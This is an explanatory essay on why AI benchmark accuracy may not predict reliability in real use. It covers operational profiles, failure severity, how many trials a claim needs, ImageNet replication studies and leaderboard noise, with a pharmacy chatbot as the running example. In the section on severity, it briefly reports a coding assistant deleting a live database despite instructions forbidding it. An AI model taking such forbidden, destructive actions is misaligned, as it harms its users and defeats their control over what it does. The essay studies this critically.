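# Does an accurate AI system work reliably where it is used? How to test for the difference

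## What accuracy measures and what reliability in use adds

An AI system's accuracy is the share of test items on which its output matches the answer the testers count as correct. Developers publish accuracy figures to compare models, and a buyer may read them as a forecast of how well the system will work in their own office or clinic. Reliability in use is instead the probability that the system will do what its users need, without failure, under stated conditions.

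Accuracy and reliability often rise together, but one can improve much more than the other. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that take actions such as editing files or placing orders as well as answering questions. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a good deal, while reliability rose only a little on the measures they chose. How much this finding shows depends on the definitions of accuracy and reliability.

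### How an accuracy figure is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, divides a benchmark into a test dataset separate from the training data, a task that links inputs to outputs, and a metric that summarizes the results, usually in one number. For language models, the dataset often consists of questions paired with reference answers that testers treat as correct.

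The testers put each question to the model and collect the output. A grader then decides whether the output counts as correct. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the output with the reference answer, or another AI model. Each decision becomes a 1 or a 0, and the score is the mean of these. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) gives the formula

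$$y_c = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} r_{c,t}$$

where $r_{c,t}$ is 1 if model version $c$ passed task $t$ and 0 if it failed, and $T_c$ is the set of tasks for which version $c$ has a result. A version that passes 910 tasks out of 1,000 scores 91%. The small $c$ on $T_c$ matters more than it looks. If some runs crashed or never took place, two versions' scores are averages over different tasks, and part of the gap between them may come from the tasks.

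An accuracy figure is the share of answers that a grader judged correct against a reference answer, and graders make mistakes too. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a project that builds coding benchmarks, three engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a model for missing details that were in the reference solution but not in the task description. The sample is small, and only one engineer looked at each task.

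### What the average leaves out

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot for questions about medicines. A parent writes that her two-year-old has a fever, then asks in a second message for the recommended dose of a common painkiller. The chatbot replies with the correct adult dose, which could injure her child. A benchmark that contained only her second message, with the adult dose as its reference answer, would score the reply as correct.

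A failure is an output or action that does not give the stated user what the stated task requires. By that definition the reply failed, though the same words would have been a success if sent to an adult with a headache. The case is harder if the parent never mentions the child, because the verdict then depends on who uses the chatbot and for what. If the pharmacy offers it to families, a reply that neither asks who the medicine is for nor says "adults only" is arguably still a failure. The same reply is not a failure if only pharmacists can log in and they use the chatbot to look up adult doses.

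The mix of users and requests can change accuracy substantially, because a plain mean gives every test task equal weight. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test questions are about adults and 100 are about children, and a chatbot answers 95% of the first group and 55% of the second correctly. Its accuracy is 91%. In a children's clinic, where nine questions in ten concern children, the same chatbot would be right about 59% of the time, even if the benchmark contained no errors. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) borrows from educational testing the principle that a score is meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the domain the tester has in mind. For an evaluator, that domain is the context of use. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines this context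 as the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. Software engineers also estimate how often each request and condition will occur, and they call the resulting list the operational profile.

Severity is how bad the consequences of a failure are, regardless of how often it happens. A chatbot loses one mark whether it gives a child the adult dose or an adult the child's dose, but the second mistake probably leaves someone with a headache, while the first could do much more harm. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object that agents' success rates do not separate a harmless formatting slip from the deletion of files. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. They propose recording how often an agent breaks a rule, rating how bad the breaches are, and multiplying the two. They keep the result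 out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average.

An answer can also be right in general and wrong for the person who asked. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, describes advice that is "theoretically correct but practically unsuitable for the specific patient". Such cases may be common. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) evaluates a language-model system that reviewed patients' medicines in Britain's National Health Service. Of the 178 failures the evaluators recorded, 25 were factual errors. In the other 153, the system misjudged the situation, for instance by applying a protocol without adjusting it to the patient. These counts come from one system in one setting and don't show how often it failed, but they suggest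 that a test of medical facts would have caught only a small part of what went wrong.

Reliability in use also depends on what people do with the output. The parent might measure out the dose, or she might read the box, notice the age limit and ring the pharmacist. The answer's accuracy is fixed before any of this happens. ISO's definition of effectiveness includes these actions, because it concerns the accuracy and completeness with which *users* reach their goals. By that definition, a correct answer achieves nothing if the user misreads it, and a wrong answer may waste only a minute if the user catches it. Much therefore depends on whether users over-rely on the AI, which means accepting an output they would have rejected if they had checked it properly.

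### Accuracy, precision, reliability, safety and usefulness

Several of these words have older meanings that readers may have in mind. In metrology, the science of measurement, accuracy is the closeness of a measured value to the true value. JCGM's *measurement accuracy*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, adds that accuracy in this sense is not a quantity and has no numerical value. AI testers use the word for a percentage. The definition in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, fits benchmarks better because it allows closeness to values that people accept as true, such as reference answers.

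The word "precision" is more confusing because it has at least three senses. In everyday speech, a precise answer is a detailed one. "7.35 millilitres" is more precise than "about seven" but may be just as wrong. In JCGM's term *measurement precision*, the word means close agreement among repeated measurements, so a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is precise but inaccurate. For people who test classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, precision is the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged. If the pharmacy's software flags 50 prescriptions as dangerous and 40 of them are, its precision is 80%, however many dangerous ones it missed. Its recall is the share of all dangerous prescriptions that it flagged.

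In the standards that NIST draws on, reliability means that something does what its users require and keeps doing it for a stated period under stated conditions. An accuracy figure doesn't have to specify a user, a period or conditions. A system with a narrow scope can be very reliable within its limits. For example, a program that answers questions about ten common medicines and refers everything else to a pharmacist might do badly on a general medical benchmark but serve the pharmacy's customers well.

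Safety is whether a system avoids causing harm. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours half the time is unreliable but nearly harmless. Usefulness is whether the output helps someone reach a goal, and it can conflict with safety. A chatbot that refuses every question about medicines will never recommend a dangerous dose, but it won't help customers who ask about them.

### Rival names for the same gap

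There is no single agreed term for the difference between scoring well and working well in use. In medicine the usual phrase is "contextual error", which was first applied to human doctors. For *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz, Weaver and their co-workers sent actors posing as patients to physicians who did not know they were acting. The physicians produced an error-free plan of care in 73% of uncomplicated visits. The figure fell to 22% when the patient's circumstances, such as money, behaviour or access to care, complicated the case, and to 9% when there was a medical complication as well. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* gives the example of a diabetic patient whose blood sugar is rising because their caregiver has fallen ill, which textbook knowledge of diabetes would not reveal. *One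 Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) applies the phrase to medical AI outputs that look reasonable but miss something about the patient or the setting.

Software engineers have their own term, "quality-in-use". ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) treats the context of use as a precondition for any statement about quality-in-use, because the effect on the people concerned changes with the context.

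Two works from 2026 define reliability differently. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the engineering definition, the probability of providing the required service without failure in future use. The same model can therefore be more reliable for one person than for another, because they ask it for different things. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a plain-language post about the agent study, describe a "capability-reliability gap". They distinguish accuracy, which concerns how often a system fails, from reliability, which concerns how it fails: whether it behaves the same way each time, copes with small disturbances, can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and keeps its mistakes within bounds.

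An agent can be reliable in one of these senses and unreliable in the other. If it fails the same task on every attempt, it gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome, one of the twelve measures in the agent study, but by Zhao's definition it is completely unreliable for anyone who needs that task done. Consistency is still worth measuring, since people can work around a failure they can foresee. But a user who wants to know whether the job will get done needs a probability of failure, which is the engineering sense meant by "reliability in use".

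Whether high accuracy is enough by itself also depends on which sense of reliability is meant. The post considers the objection that unpredictable failures stop mattering once they are rare enough. It replies that this would take something like 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy where an agent acts alone and the stakes are high, and that agents built on language models did not seem to be on track for it. Under the engineering definition, the objection is partly right. If the test items are a fair sample of real use and the grader applies the users' own standard of failure, then accuracy estimates reliability in use, and improving accuracy improves reliability. Most of the difficulty is in meeting those two conditions.

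The term "contextual reliability" has a narrower meaning that can mislead anyone searching the literature for work on reliability in use. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a problem in training models, where the input features a model should rely on vary with the situation. A self-driving car should usually ignore the speed of the car in the next lane, because that driver may be running a red light or slowing to turn. At a pedestrian crossing, though, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a person the self-driving car cannot yet see. Ghosal and colleagues train one model to predict which features matter and a second to use only those, and they judge the result by its performance in the worst context rather than on average. Relying on the wrong features would make a car unreliable in use, but a car that relied on the right ones would also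 be unreliable if it warned its passenger too late to act.

### The question and the order of work

Anyone who has to choose or approve a system needs to know when higher accuracy makes its outputs more useful or safer, and how to find out for a particular use. The evaluator first states the use, because nobody can count failures before deciding what a failure is. The next step is to read published benchmark scores, since this takes little time. The evaluator then works out the consequences of the error rates, and picks a question format and a grader that resemble the real work.

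New tests are worth running only after that. Some change a detail of the situation, such as the patient's age, and check that the answer changes when, and only when, it should. Others repeat the same request many times, because a system may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Tests with the intended users, and with the people whose job is to catch the system's errors, take more time and money. A trial in live use exposes real people to any failures the earlier tests missed, so it is best left until last, and the system still needs monitoring afterwards.

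## Stating who will use the system, for what, and what counts as failure

A pharmacy chain can't test whether its chatbot "gives good advice about medicines" until it defines what counts as failure. A testable claim specifies who the users are, what they use the system for, what counts as one use, which outcomes are failures and how severe each one is, what failure rate the users can tolerate, and how confident the evaluator must be that the true rate is lower.

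### Writing a claim that a test could refute

Zhao gives an example for a customer-support system that answers billing questions and can pass customers on to staff but cannot change accounts. The buyer accepts a version only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a failure of severity 3 or worse. Such failures might include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details, or telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't.

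Suppose testers then measure a failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.9%. About 12 failures in 670 conversations would give these figures. The measured rate is below 2.5%, but the buyer should still decline, because the true rate could be above 2.5%. A longer test might show whether it is. Zhao made up the numbers to illustrate the rule, and presents the whole scheme as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated from end to end. Software engineers do have decades of experience with its main parts.

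The unit of use affects what counts as a failure. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in its second reply and corrects it in its fourth, an evaluator counting replies would record a failure, but one counting conversations might not. Zhao's conversations end with an answer, a handover to staff, the customer giving up, or a cap on the number of turns, and the evaluator has to decide in advance how to score each ending. The software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same choice of unit for aircraft in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

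Failure is best defined by its effect on the user. In *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), the same two authors point out that a writer who loses an article doesn't care whether the word processor had a bug, another program interfered, or the manual left out a side effect. Likewise, a parent who receives the wrong dose doesn't care whether the model misremembered it or a search tool fetched the wrong leaflet. Some failures matter more than others, which is why Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, sort them into severity classes. For the pharmacy, an evaluator might start with something like this:

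| Severity | Example of a failure | Tolerated rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Advice that could seriously injure someone | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | Advice the customer cannot use, so that they have to ring the pharmacist | 1 in 50 |
| 1 | Wrong opening hours | 1 in 20 |

The evaluator can check whether a tolerated rate is acceptable by multiplying it by the expected traffic. If the chatbot handles 200 conversations a day, or 73,000 a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 73 seriously dangerous answers a year. That is probably far too many, unless customers would otherwise get worse advice. Littlewood and Strigini likewise argue that because human surgeons also make mistakes, a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce the risk to patients.

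### One system, many failure rates

A chatbot that does well on a benchmark of mostly adult questions can do badly in a children's clinic. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system differed greatly from one site to another. In Zhao's view, a single reliability figure for a model therefore has no definite meaning until someone says whose requests it covers.

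The calculation is a weighted sum:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} p(x)\, f(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the user's requests that are of kind $x$, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on that kind and 0 if it does not. A language model's answers to the same request can vary, so its $f(x)$ is usually a probability between 0 and 1. The shares $p(x)$ make up the operational profile.

If a model fails on 1% of type A requests and 20% of type B requests, its failure rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of each is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. A user whose requests are 95% type A and 5% type B would see a failure rate of 1.95%, while a user with 40% type A and 60% type B would see 12.4%. The benchmark figure is more than five times the first user's failure rate and somewhat below the second's.

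The mix can also determine which model is better. Suppose another model fails on 5% of each type. It ranks first on the benchmark and is the better choice for the second user, but the first user's failures would more than double if they switched to it.

These differences grow over repeated use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. If failures are independent, the first user has an 82% chance of getting ten good answers in a row from the original model, and the second user has a 27% chance. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading-comprehension tests in that group's evaluation, and that changing only the assumed mix of the two tests substantially changed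 its estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative, since the group did not measure what users asked.

### Building the operational profile

Musa and Ackerman suggest getting the frequencies from conversations with customers and users, and from studies of existing systems. The pharmacy could sort a few months of its telephone and email enquiries by type, and ask the counter staff about questions that nobody writes down. A short pilot in which a pharmacist checks every reply before it goes out would show what people type into a chatbot, which may differ from what they ask a person.

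People must be able to recognize each type of request from the request alone. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested AI models that read a chemical's official hazard statements off a web page. They divided the chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several. That worked for analysing the test, but the number of statements is part of the answer the system has to produce. They acknowledge that sorting real requests this way would require a substitute known beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

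A log is only a sample of use, so it gives a range for each share. If $m$ of the $M$ requests in a log are of one type, Tunctürk and colleagues put that type's expected share between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ is a small number that sets how much weight the evaluator gives to beliefs held before seeing the log. With $s = 2$ and a log of 200 requests, ten of them about children, the range for children is 5.0% to 5.9%. A type that never appears in the log gets a range of 0 to 1%, which is more honest than zero. But it gets that range only if the evaluator thought of the type and put it on the list.

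Rare users are easy to leave out, but they can raise the failure rate substantially. Suppose the pharmacy's profile contains no carers of infants, and the chatbot fails 1% of the time for everyone else. If carers of infants are 2% of users and the chatbot fails them 30% of the time, the true failure rate is about 1.6%, not the 1% the evaluator estimated. Zhao suggests collecting extra data on rare requests with serious consequences, then correcting for the over-sampling.

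Logs also become outdated, and a new tool can change the behaviour they record. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) observe that office software often changes the way its users work, so the conditions of use keep changing. Customers who find the chatbot answers at midnight may start asking it things they once saved for a doctor. An older system's log is also biased because it includes only people who were willing to use that system.

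Evaluators can repeat the calculation with several plausible usage profiles and see whether the decision changes. Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log, so they assumed that 20% of requests would concern single-hazard chemicals. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened their range for the failure probability of a combined system from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The 2.6 points came from uncertainty about the models, so in that case more testing would have helped more than better usage data.

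### Looking for faults and estimating how often they matter

An evaluator with a good profile of how a system will be used can still run the wrong kind of test. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. Many AI benchmarks resemble debug testing. They use hard or unusual tasks because easy ones reveal little, so the resulting failure rate is for a mix of requests that no user sends.

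The classic evidence that the two purposes diverge comes from Edward Adams, who traced the failures that customers reported in nine widely used IBM products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Customers still ran into them, because a fault that rare causes about one failure a year when 5,000 customers run the program all year. Zhao calculates that fixing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year for a single user, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

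Cobb and Mills (1990) tabulated Adams's data in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. The two rarest classes of fault accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would meet, while the two most common classes accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. Cobb and Mills calculated that tests drawn from real usage would lengthen the time between failures about 21 times as effectively as tests designed to exercise every path through the code.

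They were promoting a development method built on usage testing, and their figure is based on the assumptions that the alternative finds rare and common faults equally easily and that all failures are equally bad. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years might be the one that gives a child an adult dose, which is a good reason to keep looking for rare faults even though fixing them barely changes the average. Deliberate misuse is another reason. An attacker picks whichever request works, so how often that request occurs in ordinary use doesn't indicate the risk.

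An evaluator who deliberately looks for failures can still estimate how often the system fails in use by reweighting the results. If a type of request makes up one in a thousand real requests but half of the test, each failure on it should count as 0.002 of a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used this technique on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in certain versions. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. By sampling the versions that caused more failures more often and reweighting, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs for an equally precise estimate. They could then distinguish two models that both scored above 99.9% on one problem, with failure rates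 of 0.025% and 0.061%.

The profile gave every version of a problem the same frequency. That is convenient for mathematics exercises, but customers are unlikely to send every version of a request equally often. Reweighting also cannot make up for requests that the test left out. If the test includes no infants, for example, reweighting its results will not show how often the system fails on infants.

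### How many trials a claim needs

When a test finds no failures, a simple rule gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$, as long as the trials are independent. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were $3/n$ or higher, $n$ trials without a failure would happen at most one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hear of a series of operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Thirty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of nearly 10%.

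| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 trials at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. An evaluator who restarts the count after each failure, without changing the system, will eventually reach 3,000 clean trials even if the system is unreliable. Musa and Ackerman describe a valid way to reduce testing. The buyer and the supplier agree on a profile, draw test runs from it at random, and use a chart to decide after each failure whether to accept the system, reject it or continue testing. In their example, the target is one failure per ten hours of computing time. Testing continues after failures at 8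 and 16 hours, and the system is accepted when the third failure occurs at 62 hours.

To show that it should expect no more than one seriously dangerous answer a year, the pharmacy must show a failure rate below 1 in 73,000. That takes about 219,000 conversations without such an answer, or three years of its own traffic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion about tests for harmful outputs. A clean run on 520 prompts is 77% as probable if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish the two rates. The same 520 prompts are enough to test for rates of around 1 in 100. Kaur works for a security company, APIsec, but anyone can check the argument with elementary probability.

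A vendor might also cite the developer's care and the model's success elsewhere as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out how far such evidence can support a claim of reliability. For an observer with no prior opinion, 1,000 hours without failure give only an even chance of another 1,000 without failure. An observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, must be more or less convinced before testing that the system is that reliable. In practice, the pharmacy would do better to change the claim, either by restricting the chatbot to low-stakes questions or by having a pharmacist approve any reply that mentions a dose.

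The bound also applies only to the kinds of failure the testers counted and the mix of cases they tested. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), AI models translated written descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs. All 604 cases eventually passed the conformance checks, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for that mix of prompts and models. Passing those checks does not show that a result describes the design the engineer had in mind.

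### When trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each trial adds new information. Running the same question ten times adds less than asking ten different questions, because a system that handles a question well once will probably handle it well again. Repeated runs show how consistent a system is, but they tell an evaluator little about how it will handle untested questions.

Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models ten times on each of nine chemicals, which gave 267 usable runs. They estimate that these are equivalent to between 9 and 267 independent trials. The best model, GPT-5-mini, had no failures in 90 runs. They put the upper bound on its failure probability at 3.6% when they treated the runs as independent, and at 33.5% when they counted by chemical. With the second method, they could no longer tell whether GPT-5-mini was better than a majority vote of all three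 models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed seven times, all on the same chemical.

Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of runs per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same question. With 300 questions, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

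Repetition is the most visible reason test results can depend on one another, but there are others. Several test conversations may rely on the same out-of-date leaflet, or an early mistake may affect the rest of a conversation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory from earlier tasks would break the assumption of independence. For longer interactions, it is safest to count each whole conversation as one trial and to vary the customers, medicines and source documents as widely as the profile allows.

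### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to do part of this work. These systems include some tools for hiring, credit scoring and medical care. Article 15 requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider set beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use.

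A provider therefore cannot meet the duty by quoting a general benchmark score unless it can show that the benchmark suits the declared purpose. But the Act prescribes no numerical threshold, operational profile or confidence level. The provider also writes the statement of purpose, so a narrow one makes the duty easier to meet. Buyers have reason to read that statement closely, because a company that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's obligations.

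ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from the US agency NIST with a four-stage method for building tests around an organization's own objectives. A pharmacy that followed it would still have to decide how many dangerous answers a year are too many.

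## What a published benchmark score can be used for

Once the pharmacy chain has decided which failures it can tolerate, it can look at the scores that developers and researchers have published. These are often good enough to rank the available chatbots, but rarely good enough to predict how often one of them will fail the chain's customers.

*Compass and certificate*, a 2026 essay by Koyejo from Stanford, distinguishes using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, from using it as a certificate, which has to show that a system meets some level. Koyejo argues that people who disagree about whether benchmarks work often have different uses in mind. Researchers defend benchmarks as compasses, critics in policy attack them as certificates, and Koyejo thinks both are right. In interviews cited in the essay, all the practitioners used benchmarks to compare models,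 but those who worked on products or policy often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. A research team that trusts a misleading ranking wastes some of its own time, but when an unready system passes, the harm usually falls on users who had no part in the measurement.

### Rebuilding a famous test

The best evidence that rankings can be trusted comes from image recognition. For about a decade, researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare programs that name the object in a picture. They kept tuning their programs against the same test images, so the scores might have reflected a fit to those particular images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set using the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

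They took photographs from Flickr, the image-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and kept to a similar period of uploads. They then paid online workers to look at grids of 48 images and pick out those that showed a named object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it, its "selection frequency", gave a rough measure of how easy it was to recognize. Recht and colleagues sampled 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test, and ran a decade's worth of models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed:

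| Model | Accuracy on the old test | Accuracy on the new test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning had inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount. Chance can't explain the drop, because a sample of 10,000 images has a margin of error of only about one point.

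The remaining possible explanation was the images themselves. When the group drew a different test set from the same pool, taking the images that workers had picked most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. The rule for choosing among correctly labelled photographs therefore changed the average score by about 14 points, which is roughly the spread in accuracy among all the neural networks they tested that were better than AlexNet.

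Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching had gone slightly wrong. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how easy an image is. Most Flickr candidates were harder than ImageNet's photographs, so a candidate that looked easy was often a harder image that its workers happened to select at a high rate. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained.

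A sampling flaw that careful researchers overlooked was enough to lower the image classifiers' scores by about eight points. Correcting for it makes the classifiers look better, but an error that large is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply a score from one setting to another.

### Why the order can survive when the scores fall

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of what might be going on. Every image has a difficulty, and every model $j$ has a single skill level $s_j$. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

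$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A new test changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but leaves the skills alone, so the model with more skill always scores higher. Take two models with skills 1 and 2. On images that all have difficulty 0, they score 84% and 98%. On images of difficulty 0.5, they score 69% and 93%. Both scores fall, and the better model's lead grows from 14 points to 24.

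The group intended this only as an illustration. It assumes that one number can describe a model's skill. When models have different strengths, the mix of requests can still change their ranking.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested how well accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on data from somewhere else. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when the prediction is exact. It was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, where each model was scored on the region where it did worst. For photographs of wild animals from unfamiliar camera locations, it was 0.88 for models that had first learned from ImageNet and 0.54 for models that had not.

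Medical images were the exception. Models had to spot tumours in tissue slides, and the new slides came from a hospital that had supplied no training data and stained and imaged tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new slides. A buyer who saw only the 95% score could not have known which models would do well at the new hospital.

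A higher benchmark score can even go with lower accuracy in a new setting. On the same slides, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that beyond a certain point, models with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. This can happen when a clue that helps on the old test misleads on the new one. If cows usually stand on grass in the old photographs and on sand in the new ones, relying on grass to recognize cows raises a model's accuracy on the old photographs and lowers it on the new ones. The reversal was clearest among models that the researchers had deliberately trained to differ from one another, and few buyers will be offered such models. But they also saw some reversal in four of five other datasets, using ordinary training methods.

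Benchmark rankings are best supported for broad comparisons between model designs. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images built to match ImageNet only in size. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This result helps researchers choose which design to build. The hospital results are closer to a buyer's situation, because a buyer gets a finished model that nobody will retrain on the buyer's own data.

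### How much a lead on a leaderboard means

Evidence on AI agents is more limited. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance tasks. The organizers ranked entries on a public test and then on a hidden one. In the planning track, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. As with ImageNet, scores fell but the ranking largely held, though less closely than it did there. In the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

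An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) statistically separates the effects of models, scaffolds and task difficulty. On six benchmarks, the adjusted rankings agreed substantially with the published ones when the analysis pooled data across benchmarks, but the agreement was weaker on every benchmark when each was analyzed separately.

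The top score on any leaderboard probably overstates the winner's accuracy, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. Suppose ten chatbots would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and they take a test of 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 83% on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes a correction for this "winner's curse" and checks it by splitting the tasks in half at random, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. An evaluator who can get the results for each question can do the same, since the half not used to pick the winner gives an unbiased score.

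Leaderboards also leave out drawbacks that matter in use, such as slow responses. In one set of maintenance tasks that Patel and colleagues describe, a simple search method reached 50% to 68% accuracy in 9 to 20 seconds, and a more elaborate one reached about 90% in roughly two minutes. The second would rank higher, but a customer at a pharmacy counter might not wait two minutes for an answer.

### High scores that did not carry over

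The objections to using scores to certify systems are strongest in medicine. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that benchmarks should be used to find candidate systems but never to justify deploying them. They point out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past records have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have brought real clinical benefits. They think approval should depend on other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow what happens after clinicians start to use a system.

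The failures show that a system with a good benchmark score can still be unreliable in use, but they don't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness, and in another that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The second wording is right if it means that a score can't settle the question on its own, but too strong if it means that scores carry no information.

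*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient. This is harder to reconcile with the successes, because if systems with modest scores have helped patients, a high score can't be strictly necessary. The two may be compatible if the successful systems had narrow jobs, like the program that covers only ten medicines.

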